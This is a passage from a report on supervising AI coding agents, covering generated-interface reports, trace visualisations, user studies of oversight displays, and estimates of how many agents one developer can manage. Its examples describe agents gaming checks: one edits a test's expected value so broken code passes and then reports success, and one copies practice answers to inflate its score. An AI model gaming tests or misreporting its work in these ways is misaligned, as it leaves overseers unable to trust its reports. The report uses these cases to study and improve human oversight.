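| Chat with Claude 3.7 (Chen and colleagues) | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Chat with GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Chat, on the raters' own questions (Chen and colleagues) | 50.8% | 41.1% | 8.2% |

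The advantage is modest in the last row, which is closest to ordinary use. People may judge a page less by its looks and more by whether it answers the question when the question is their own rather than somebody else's. The questions also differed, since people brought personal and emotional ones that the prepared set hardly covered.

Some of the larger margins probably have causes other than format. Claude 3.7 had added a separate document or small program to 26% of its chat replies, and Chen and colleagues removed these additions to leave only text, which may have made some replies incomplete. Google's page generator had long design instructions and could search the web and create images, while the Markdown answers were a model's standard output. Raters were therefore comparing answers that differed in content as well as format.

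Preference for generated interfaces also varied by subject. Chen and colleagues found it was strongest in data analysis and visualisation, at 93.8%, compared with 50% in advanced AI and machine learning. They suggest that ordinary text still works well for explanations with a lot of mathematics. The percentages are rough because each subject had only about ten questions. An agent's report on a code change might resemble either subject, depending on whether it mainly presents measurements or an argument.

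Generation speed did not affect the ratings in Google's comparison, because raters saw finished pages. In real use, a page often takes a minute or two to generate, and the system of Chen and colleagues can take several minutes. That is a long wait for an answer in a chat, but it matters less at the end of an hour's work by an agent, when the developer may not be at the desk.

### Liking a page and checking it

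Neither study tested whether people understood the answers, remembered them or noticed mistakes in them. Chen and colleagues asked raters which answer was clearer, but that records only an impression of clarity. Raters preferred the generated interface to GPT-4o by a much wider margin on looks (80% to 13%) than on clarity of information (54% to 38%) or on how efficiently a user could reach their goal (54% to 41%).

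The raters' comments suggest that generated pages might help understanding by reducing mental effort. Of the comments about mental effort, 78.5% favoured the generated interface, and one rater said it broke a complicated subject into manageable steps. For simpler requests, some people found the extra controls got in the way and a plain list of steps was enough.

Other comments are more worrying for supervision. Some raters found both answers reasonable but still called the generated one more professional or thought its advice sounder. Only 3.3% of comments were about credibility, but 86.5% of those favoured the generated interface. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished, tool-like presentation may make users overconfident when the contents are false. If that happens with agents' reports, a polished page could make a silent defect harder to find, because readers would see less reason to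 look for one. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in a Markdown report and in a web page with the same contents, then counting how many readers notice it in each.

The page is also software, so it can fail. Leviathan and colleagues found errors in 29% of the pages that an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced for the LMArena prompts, and in none of those from Gemini 3. Working pages also vary considerably in quality. Chen and colleagues compared their more elaborate system with Claude 3.7 simply told to solve the problem with a user interface, and raters preferred the elaborate system's version by 75% to 17%.

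An interactive page could still help people catch errors that they tend to miss when only reading. Suppose the agent that repaired the shop's discounts reports in Markdown that prices now round to two decimal places. This is true, and a busy developer may accept it without seeing a problem. If the report were a web page with a small calculator, the developer could enter a 999 yen item with 10% off, get 899.10 yen, and notice that prices in yen have to be whole numbers.

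The calculator helps only if it runs the shop's own code. If the agent wrote a separate version of the discount rule for the page and handled yen correctly there, the developer would see the correct price while the shop kept charging the wrong one.

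## Do graphical views of an agent's record help people understand it?

An agent's final report leaves out most of what the agent did. The trace contains the rest, but it can run to tens of thousands of lines. Several research groups have built displays that turn a trace into a graph, a timeline or a tree, and tested them on people. People usually found facts faster and more accurately with these displays, but there is much less evidence that they got better at judging whether the agent's work was right.

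### From a raw trace to a readable view

The displays look different, but the software behind them prepares a trace in similar ways, starting by capturing events. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which records each event's action, the state of the session at that point, the output, the time and the state afterwards. VibeTrace then sorts the events into 12 types, such as reading a file, writing to one, running a command or asking for permission.

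Sorting events by purpose is harder, because an agent can use the same command for different reasons. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents software that classifies a command by what the agent did before it. If the agent runs the tests before editing anything, the software can label this as looking for the bug, and if it runs them after an edit, as checking the repair. This rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the agent runs the tests after an edit to look for a second bug.

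Jyu and colleagues' software also merges repeated actions into a single point on a graph. They applied it to 3,973 coding-agent traces averaging 35,664 lines each. The graphs averaged about 35 points, so each point stands for roughly a thousand lines.

Many systems use a language model to write short summaries. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a viewer that saves a copy of the code after every tool call and uses one to describe what changed. Clicking on the description opens the exact diff. Clicking on a step in the timeline in *Agent ATO* (2026) similarly opens the command's output, and pointing at a step highlights every other step with the same label, which makes repeated searches or test runs easy to spot. The timeline is meant to help people find the parts of the log worth reading, so they still need the log.

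These links to the evidence matter because the summary may be wrong. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users questioned the reliability of summaries that agents write about their own work and preferred displays based on actions they could verify.

### One trace in three forms

Suppose the online shop's agent repairs the discount rule in 80 seconds. This is a shortened version of the raw log:

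```
10:02:00  RUN   npm test
          2 failed, 41 passed
10:02:20  READ  src/discount.js
10:02:25  NOTE  Prices have two decimal places, so round to cents.
10:02:30  EDIT  src/discount.js
          - return price * rate
          + return roundHalfEven(price * rate, 2)
10:02:35  RUN   npm test
          1 failed: 12.50 less 15%, expected 10.63, got 10.62
10:02:55  EDIT  test/discount.test.js
          - expect(total).toBe(10.63)
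          + expect(total).toBe(10.62)
10:03:00  RUN   npm test
          43 passed
```

The agent might summarise this as "I corrected the rounding of discounted prices. All tests now pass."

On a timeline where each square is five seconds, the same session looks like this:

```
Run tests   ■■■■···■■■■·■■■■
Read        ····■···········
Note        ·····■··········
Edit        ······■····■····
```

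The raw log shows that the agent made a mistaken assumption about decimal places and that, when a test still failed, it changed the price the test expected instead of correcting the code. The developer should know about both. They are easy to see in a log this short but would be easy to miss in a full-length one.

The summary takes a few seconds to read but leaves out both problems. "All tests now pass" is even true.

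The timeline shows an edit between the last two test runs. An experienced developer might open it to see what changed, but the square doesn't show that the agent edited a test. The assumption about decimal places also appears only as a square. Test runs fill 12 of the 16 columns, while the two edits fill one each.

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, describe this weakness in their timeline of the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer. Long phases can crowd out short but important ones. The paper's other display divides the screen into blocks that open to show smaller blocks. It makes the overall structure clearer but the order harder to follow, and a brief phase starts out the same size as a long one.

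### Finding facts in a trace

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, a display that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Eight people each studied two finished sessions, one in AgentGUI and one in the Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer for the same kind of agent. In one session, the agent had trained a program to classify medical images. In the other, it had tried to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each session, such as what the agent did, how long each part took and which files it produced.

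The eight participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Some of the difference in accuracy comes from one person who scored 50% with the dashboard, where the other seven averaged about 84%.

AgentGUI and the Hermes Dashboard are both graphical, so the test compared two ways of arranging the same kinds of information, not graphics against text. With AgentGUI, people saved the most time on questions about the agent's output files (74 seconds) and about how long things took (59 seconds). AgentGUI has a chart of how the agent spent its time, whereas dashboard users had to work this out from the times on individual messages, so it isn't surprising that the chart was faster.

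Yan and colleagues asked twenty people ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real coding sessions. For half the questions, participants saw the output of OpenCode, a terminal program, and for the other half they saw VibeTrace's graph of the same events. They got 95% right with the graph, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the terminal output, taking 100 seconds.

That is the best evidence so far that a graph can be easier to understand than a terminal. But the participants didn't supervise an agent, as De Masi proposed; they filled in an online questionnaire about work that had already happened. To answer some questions, they had to locate an error, and VibeTrace marks failed steps in red.

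Jyu and colleagues found a much larger difference in a study of only five people. Participants had ten minutes to search 25 traces for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 2 of 25 answers right with a command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with the graph. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had practised before they used the graph. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search. The shop's developer would rarely need to find a command repeated 20 times, though someone studying how agents behave might.

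Marking failures in red helps people find them, but they still have to work out which ones matter. One of Yan and colleagues' expert testers asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the results as a web page. The graph showed three failures. One came from a search service that had received too many requests, and it did no harm because later searches worked. The other two stopped the agent from saving its results, so it never produced the page. The tester learned this by opening the failed steps and then reading the summary at the end.

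### Understanding the agent's approach

Felder and colleagues asked 18 people to describe how a model had reasoned, using its raw text and each of the two displays. On a scale from 0 to 2, the median score for these descriptions was 1.5 with either display and 1 with the raw text. With the displays, people also made much smaller errors when estimating how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work. Both results follow partly from the design of the displays, which already summarized each phase and showed its share of the total.

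The displays didn't help people decide whether the model's final answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged this correctly with the raw text, 17 with the nested blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check, so there was little room for improvement. The displays didn't save a significant amount of time either.

In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fourteen researchers each reviewed two research projects that an agent had carried out alone. The agent worked for an average of 84 minutes per project and collected or produced about 170 items, mostly papers but also hypotheses, experiments and findings. For one project, the researchers had a chat log and a file viewer. For the other, they also had Atlas, which shows the agent's decisions as a tree, including the options the agent postponed or rejected and its reasons.

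Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the log. The log contained the same rejected options, but people had trouble finding them. Eight participants treated the unused branches as a list of ideas to return to.

These are ratings, though, and the study didn't test whether people had understood the decisions correctly. Some participants found the two displays about equally useful for judging whether findings contradicted each other or answered the research question. One said they could read the final documents just as easily in both.

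Some displays include the answer the reader is looking for. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) showed failed coding sessions to 20 people as a raw trace, a trace with a chatbot's explanation, or a structured report with a diagram. Among the ten technical participants, 42% identified the cause from the raw trace, 68% with the chatbot's explanation and 89% from the report. Their confidence on a 1-to-7 scale was 3.2, 4.8 and 6.1, respectively.

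But the report included a diagnosis and a recommended fix, so participants could do well by repeating them. The software classified 26 of the 32 failures correctly, and Joshi's results don't show whether people noticed when the diagnosis was wrong. Participants also knew from the start that the agent had failed, which a supervisor usually has to find out.

### Judging whether the work is right

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

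In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The pizza order was wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

The most common aquarium error, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it. A clearer display of that trace would still have shown the wrong number of items.

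For the second study, the researchers made three new displays by hand:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- *Citation* explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- *Specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made. For the aquarium, one requirement might be to use the price for a five-year-old, and one assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington State.

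Participants used each display to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong. Eight of the 12 people had also taken part in the first study.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this kind of reasoning. It can show that the agent visited the aquarium's website and calculated a total without showing that the agent guessed one of the prices.

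The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks, and some may have been harder. *Specification* also took the longest. Some people found it confusing to see requirements without the steps behind them, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

The third study tried to fix this by putting the list of requirements and assumptions next to the full trace. Each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

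Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, which isn't a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 errors with each display.

| Participant's judgement | Number, old / new | Average time, old / new | Confidence out of 7, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught a wrong answer | 13 / 13 | 271 s / 230 s | 3.54 / 4.23 |
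| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 / 11 | 252 s / 234 s | 3.64 / 4.82 |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 / 24 | 208 s / 211 s | 5.05 / 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 / 0 | 151 s / – | 1.50 / – |

When people caught an error, they did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. This is an effect of 0.65 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower, so the difference could be due to chance. People who accepted wrong answers were more confident with the new display by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero.

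If the pattern is real, it is a problem for supervisors. With the old display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have led them to keep checking. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases, so the shop's developer would have no more reason to recheck a bad repair than a good one. If the developer also used the time saved to review more repairs, more mistakes would get through each day.

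Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had added the ticks by hand but relied on the agent's account, so they ticked any requirement listed as met in the trace, even when it had not been met. One participant said the ticks made the system look completely certain.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. A developer can similarly confirm that 10% off €20 is €18 but never check prices in yen.

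### How much detail to show

The displays worked best when the researchers supplied a question whose answer was in the trace. A person judging whether the agent's work is right first has to think of the question.

In one session from the AgentGUI study, the agent was supposed to improve a set of instructions, using practice questions to measure its progress. It copied answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which the task forbade. The score reached 100% on the practice questions but was 42% on the real test. A person could correctly say which files the agent had written and how long it took without realising that the practice score no longer measured progress.

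AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a second AI model that checks an agent's work against a list of criteria and sends it back if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a task with 15 required files, with 50 runs for each of four model sizes. For the model that gained most, one check raised the average completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring only measured whether the files existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manager could recognise bad work.

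Most of the displays let people choose how much to see. AgentGUI has a feed of the agent's actions, a chart of its time, a list of commands and their output, and a technical log of every call to the model. People seem to use these levels selectively. Yan and colleagues' expert testers usually began with the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part of the graph, and then opened the details. They wanted to answer particular questions, not reconstruct the whole session.

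This works only if something in the overview prompts the right question. In interviews for the Atlas study, one researcher reported finding by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another caught an incorrect condition in the code that had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because an expert could see that the result looked suspicious. A flowchart would probably show each experiment as a box marked "run experiment". The full trace would contain the mistakes among thousands of irrelevant lines.

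Putting the most consequential steps at the top seems more useful than shortening every step equally. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study liked seeing the agent's assumptions and wanted to know what it had looked for and failed to find. In the shop example, two lines would be enough: "Assumed all prices have two decimal places" and "Changed the expected price in one test". Each could link to its step in the log.

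The researchers chose the assumptions in those studies by hand. A program would have to identify the line about decimal places as worth showing. If it missed that line, the developer couldn't tell from the list that anything was missing. When two participants in the final study saw few or no assumptions, they suspected that the overview had left something out.

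## How can one person keep track of several agents?

A developer with one agent can study its trace, but a developer with several first has to decide which one to look at. Researchers who studied people controlling teams of robots met the same problem and worked out an estimate, called *fan-out*, of how many robots one person can manage.

### An estimate from robotics

The estimate uses two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is interaction time divided by the sum of the two. If one robot takes a quarter of the person's time, the person can manage four. Rearranged, that gives:

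fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each of the shop developer's agents can work for 10 minutes before it finishes or gets stuck, and the developer then needs 3 minutes to read the result and give a new instruction. The developer can manage about four agents (10 ÷ 3 + 1 ≈ 4.3), because while one agent works, the developer has time to deal with three others.

Fan-out depends heavily on how long the agents can work alone. The median request in the TraceLab logs kept an agent busy for 38 seconds. With interaction time still at three minutes, that gives a fan-out of 1.2, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting.

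*One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that an engineer on the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, might have as many as 50 agents running. If each agent needed three minutes of attention at a time, it would have to work for almost two and a half hours between interruptions for the engineer to keep up. Kathy Kam, who leads the team, describes the engineer's job as designing the work so that each agent can run with as little interruption as possible.

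Neglect time is hard to judge from outside. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be quickly approaching its target while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can look busy for ten minutes as it rewrites the refunds code, even though its neglect time ended when it opened the wrong file.

How many agents a person can manage also depends on how much they trust them. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck. The figures were much too high. Videos showed that users redirected robots before they reached a dead end, and gave them shorter tasks because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. So a cautious developer will manage fewer agents than a trusting one with the same software, though the caution may be justified.

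### Waiting and regaining context

The formula assumes that the developer turns to each agent the moment it needs something. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. This is what waiting does to the example with 10 minutes of neglect time:

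| Situation | Interaction time | Wait time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer responds at once | 3 min | 0 min | 4.3 |
| Each agent waits two minutes | 3 min | 2 min | 3.0 |
| The developer also needs a minute to remember the task | 4 min | 2 min | 2.7 |
| Each agent's question also goes unnoticed for five minutes | 4 min | 7 min | 1.9 |

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue while the operator was busy, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention, which is a good argument for clear signals. Including both kinds of wait cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67%, depending on the display.

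The drone experiment also compared text with graphics. One group saw the schedule as a table, and another saw the same information as a coloured timeline. Both groups took about the same time to deal with a drone after selecting it, but with only three people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

A third group had the timeline plus suggestions for avoiding busy periods. They spent so long perfecting the future schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. A dashboard that keeps proposing improvements to the plan could distract a developer in the same way.

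Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure how long people took to remember what a drone was doing after switching to it, because mouse clicks don't show when someone has remembered. Olsen and Wood treat this recall as one of four parts of interaction time: the person checks all the robots and chooses one, recalls its goals and problems, works out what to do, and gives the command. The first two parts probably take longer with more robots. If so, adding a fifth agent also makes the developer slower with the other four.

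Few people can work at the limit for long anyway. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would occupy the shop's developer for 12 of every 13 minutes, or 92% of the time, while three would take 69%.

Supervisors can lose less time to switching between agents by letting work pile up. Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, advises developers to review four agents in one sitting instead of checking one, doing something else and then having to refocus for the next. The agents wait longer, but the developer spends less time on each one. The delay would be reckless with a drone that has flown into a danger zone, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually does no harm while it waits. Delay is riskier when an agent is still working and doing the wrong thing.

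All of these figures are rough ceilings. Cummings and Mitchell say their formula gives an upper limit, not an exact prediction, and *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer model that is more accurate than those based on neglect time. The formulas above also treat the machines as independent, but coding agents often aren't, because two of them may need to change the same file.

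### How developers manage by themselves

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents in a research organisation at Microsoft. Half were doctoral students working as interns. The participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions open, 49% with one, and 6% without AI.

Eight of the 14 people usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. That is close to the robot estimate, though it may also be about as many windows as fit on a screen. Each person's maximum ranged from three to eight, although one person also described sending small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They typically started a second session because they were tired of waiting for the first.

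Eleven participants split the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. Some used worktrees, which are separate working copies of the same code. Two more cautious participants gave each agent its own project, while another let agents overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards. One participant found that untangling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

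Remembering was also a problem. One person returned to the first window and could neither recall nor find the instructions they had given there. Seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they read to catch up and gave to the next session as background. One person who relied on such files said they were "not looking at code."

Ten of the 14 people arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, sometimes in windows too small to show much detail. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Many watched for a spinning symbol to stop.

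The supervisors stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error, or took much longer than it should have. In one case, a deployment that normally took two or three minutes was still running after ten. They most often missed the questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. A session that has stopped to ask a question is easy to overlook because it is quieter than one that is working.

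### What ParallelPilot adds

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot around these habits. It is a web page that sits beside the agents' usual terminals and doesn't replace them.

In ParallelPilot, the user starts by pasting tickets, which are short descriptions of work, into a planning view. An AI model looks for tasks that would change the same file and tasks that depend on another task's result. In the online shop, the discount repair and a new voucher feature might both change `discount.js`, so the plan would schedule one after the other. A redesign of the product page could run at the same time. ParallelPilot suggests three agents by default, and the user can rearrange the timeline or ask an assistant whether a fourth would save any time. Each agent works in its own copy of the code.

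Once the agents start, ParallelPilot keeps a log in three layers. The bottom layer is the full record of events and conversations. The middle layer is a shorter "session memory" of decisions, changes and progress, and the top layer is a one-line summary. A small AI model writes the top two layers in the background, so the user doesn't have to interrupt an agent to ask for a recap.

The dashboard has a card for each task, arranged in columns for done, running and next. A card is blue while its agent works. It turns yellow, blinks and shows the reason in one line if the agent asks a question, hits an error or has been inactive for a long time. Clicking the card opens the agent's terminal, where the user can reply.

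The card turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, but the task moves to the "done" column only after the user confirms it. This is sensible because the agent may be wrong, and the dashboard doesn't check whether the work is correct.

### More work finished, no clear gain in control

Sixteen Microsoft employees tried ParallelPilot. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each had 20 minutes for six tickets on a small dating app and 20 minutes for six tickets on a shopping app. They used ParallelPilot for one app and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. With Copilot, they could open several sessions, make worktrees and keep notes as they liked. The researchers varied the order and which tool went with which app.

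The last eight rows of the table are ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Agents the person could comfortably supervise, by their own estimate | 2.56 | 4.00 | Yes |
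| Noticed when agents finished or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Found it an effort to track every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Felt confident stopping or steering agents | 3.69 | 3.81 | No |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |
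| Felt confident delegating without watching closely | 4.06 | 4.63 | No |

Participants completed tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot. Fourteen participants finished all six tickets with it, compared with eight without it, and 14 participants preferred it to their current setup.

The dashboard may not be the main reason people completed more tickets. People whose ratings for planning and coordination rose most also tended to gain most in tickets completed (a correlation of 0.55) and in speed (0.62). People whose ratings for monitoring rose most felt more efficient, but Long and colleagues found no significant link with how much they completed. These are exploratory results from 16 people, but they are plausible, because keeping two agents out of the same file prevents rework, while a blinking card only saves the time an agent would have spent waiting.

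Participants also watched a five-minute introduction to ParallelPilot and its way of organising work before they used it, so some of the benefit may have come from the introduction rather than the tool. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks shared files. Applying those lessons would have made the measured difference smaller.

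The results for control are less encouraging. With ParallelPilot, people rated themselves much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but their ratings for redirecting it barely changed. Asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the setup without it.

All five ratings of control and trust did rise slightly, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. But the ratings only measured how people felt, not how often an instruction corrected what an agent was doing. Higher trust would not have been a clear success either, since the study didn't establish how much trust the output deserved.

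The participants' explanations suggest that sample size isn't the only reason the study found no improvement. They could see from a yellow card that an agent was stuck, but to help it they still had to open the terminal and understand the code. The interface didn't show a yellow card when an agent was working steadily on the wrong approach.

The plan also encouraged people to keep the work moving. One participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and said they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. Another expected to pay less attention to what each agent was doing and more to overall progress. A third compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who thinks about goals and has less detailed knowledge when something breaks.

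Some of the tedious tracking had been useful. Two participants said they normally refreshed their memory each time they switched sessions, because they had to reconstruct what the agent was doing. With ParallelPilot they could read a summary instead. One called this "giving up my internal representation", and another, who preferred working without the tool, said they ended up "not thinking as hard". The developer saves effort on every switch but then lacks the background when an agent needs real help, much like the operators Bainbridge describes, who take over a plant without having had time to get a feel for it.

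It is unclear how much of this would carry over to an ordinary working day. A person can hold most of 20 minutes' work in their head, so the study probably underestimates the difficulty of regaining context. Over a week, good notes might help more than they did here, but familiarity with the code might also fade further. The study may also underestimate the gain in speed, because the people who finished all six tickets early had nothing left to do.

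A more serious limitation is that participants didn't have to review the code. Long and colleagues checked that each ticket reported as complete matched a change in the code, but they didn't test how carefully participants had verified the change. Review is part of interaction time, so if the shop's developer had to read each diff properly, they could manage fewer agents than the participants did, and some of the 63% would disappear. Some tickets counted as finished could also contain undetected defects.

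Long and colleagues suggest that tools should make it quick to get from a status to the code and decisions behind it, and should adjust how much they hide to suit the task. A change to how the shop's database stores prices deserves more of the developer's attention than a corrected typo, even if both cards are green.

### What current products show

Commercial products now include some of the things that the interviewees had improvised. Claude Code's dashboard, mentioned earlier, is one example.

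Anthropic has redesigned Projects, a feature that used to be a place to keep files, instructions and separate chats. The full title of Anthropic's *Projects redesigned* calls the change "from folder to conversation". In *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Projects So One Chat Runs Your Work in Parallel*, Faisal (2026) explains that the user writes everything in one main chat, and Claude coordinates the work by giving each request its own thread and running the threads in parallel. An overview pane shows which threads are done and which need the user. Threads in the cloud carry on after the user closes their laptop. Some individual subscribers got the new version in September 2026, and by early December it was in public beta for Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

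The threads share the same code repositories, instructions and memory, according to Anthropic's *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する*, a page in its Japanese documentation. The user therefore doesn't have to explain the shop's rules to every agent. But a wrong note about yen in the shared memory can presumably mislead all of them.

AlphaSignal's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Code Projects to Run Parallel AI Workers Hands-Free* reports that, since a later update, the coordinator answers questions and posts updates on the threads in the main chat, so the user doesn't have to check the threads themselves. The user can also share some threads with colleagues through a read-only link.

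An overview split into "done" and "needs you" addresses the drone operators' biggest problem, which was machines waiting unnoticed. It works less well for a task that is neither finished nor visibly stuck. Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, describes a system of agents that produces about two pull requests an hour, or around 50 a day. Some tasks stall for too long at about 80% done. Cate found them by tidying the project board and clearing out the column of work that was ready to start, because the old tasks stood out once no new ones were coming in. A dashboard could help by showing how long each task has gone without progress, as ParallelPilot does for inactive sessions.

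### One orchestrator instead of many sessions

A developer can have an orchestrator watch the sessions instead of relying on a better view of them all. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes this way of working in detail. Groth is the only person at Cindori, a software company whose apps include Backdrop and Sensei.

Groth used to keep several agent threads open and was the only link between them. When a customer's bug report arrived in the support thread, Groth copied it into a coding thread while trying to remember which agents were working on which parts of the code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Codex app began letting one thread start others and send them messages. Groth used this to set up an orchestrator for each project, which handed out the work but did none of the building.

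At first, every thread had a coloured circle in its title. Green meant that a pull request was ready for a decision, yellow that the agent needed input, and red that it was stuck. Groth later dropped the circles because the Claude app already shows each thread's state.

The current system has more layers. Each product or area of work, such as Backdrop or customer support, has its own orchestrator, where Groth gives ideas and answers questions in one place. The orchestrator passes each piece of work to an agent that is responsible for one outcome, such as a repaired bug. A fresh agent reviews the result before it joins the main code. Another orchestrator sits above the rest. It sends new work to the right area, follows up on stalled work, and gives Groth one digest each morning of what needs a decision.

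In two weeks starting at the end of September, the company's code received 5,001 commits (saved sets of changes). Backdrop alone had 2,028, more than in the previous five years. The comparison exaggerates the gain because Groth used to work for a day or more before committing anything. The number of commits also doesn't measure their quality.

Groth gives the AI model most of the credit. The orchestrators had worked "fairly well" for a month in Codex, but Groth still often had to go into individual threads. After Groth moved to Claude Code and a newer model, Opus 5.5, the orchestrators followed up on work more reliably and brought back the right questions. "The setup was the same; the model made the difference," Groth writes. If so, a developer who copies the setup with a weaker model may be disappointed.

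Of Olsen and Wood's four parts, an orchestrator takes over most of the checking and choosing, and can remind the user what a task was about. The user still has to work out what to do about a difficult question, but can't do that for everything at this volume. Sensei merged 662 pull requests in five days. Spending three minutes on each would take 33 hours, or more than six and a half hours a day for one product.

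Another developer started with an orchestrator and then moved some of its work to a dashboard. *Thirty agents, one pair of eyes* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes running about 30 sessions, in which the dozen lines that mattered kept scrolling out of view under hundreds of lines of reasoning. The orchestrator helped, but by its own rough count, coordination used about 11% of all tokens over two weeks in October. Much of that was used to work out which sessions were waiting for the developer.

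PHP Boy Scout therefore built a display for a tablet or phone. Each item that needs attention appears as a card with one sentence and buttons to act on it. For harder decisions, a session has to list the options, the downsides of each, its recommendation and links to the evidence. The developer can also view any session's terminal, which stays read-only until they deliberately take control. The coordinating agent still handles some requests before they reach the developer and passes on the rest. The cards help the developer find the right session quickly, but they also let the developer merge a change after reading a single sentence.

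Both developers can still open any session, but they have less reason to, and they no longer come across things by accident. With an orchestrator between the user and the agents, the user doesn't normally see the questions it answered itself, the problems it left out as too minor, or the messages between agents.

Suppose the agent repairing the shop's discounts asks whether all prices have two decimal places. On ParallelPilot's dashboard, the agent's card would turn yellow and the developer, who knows about the customers in Japan, would say no. An orchestrator might look through the week's orders, find only euros and dollars, and answer yes. The agent would then continue without pausing, and the next morning's digest would list the discount repair as ready. The developer might still catch the mistake if the digest also listed each question the orchestrator had answered for them and its answer.

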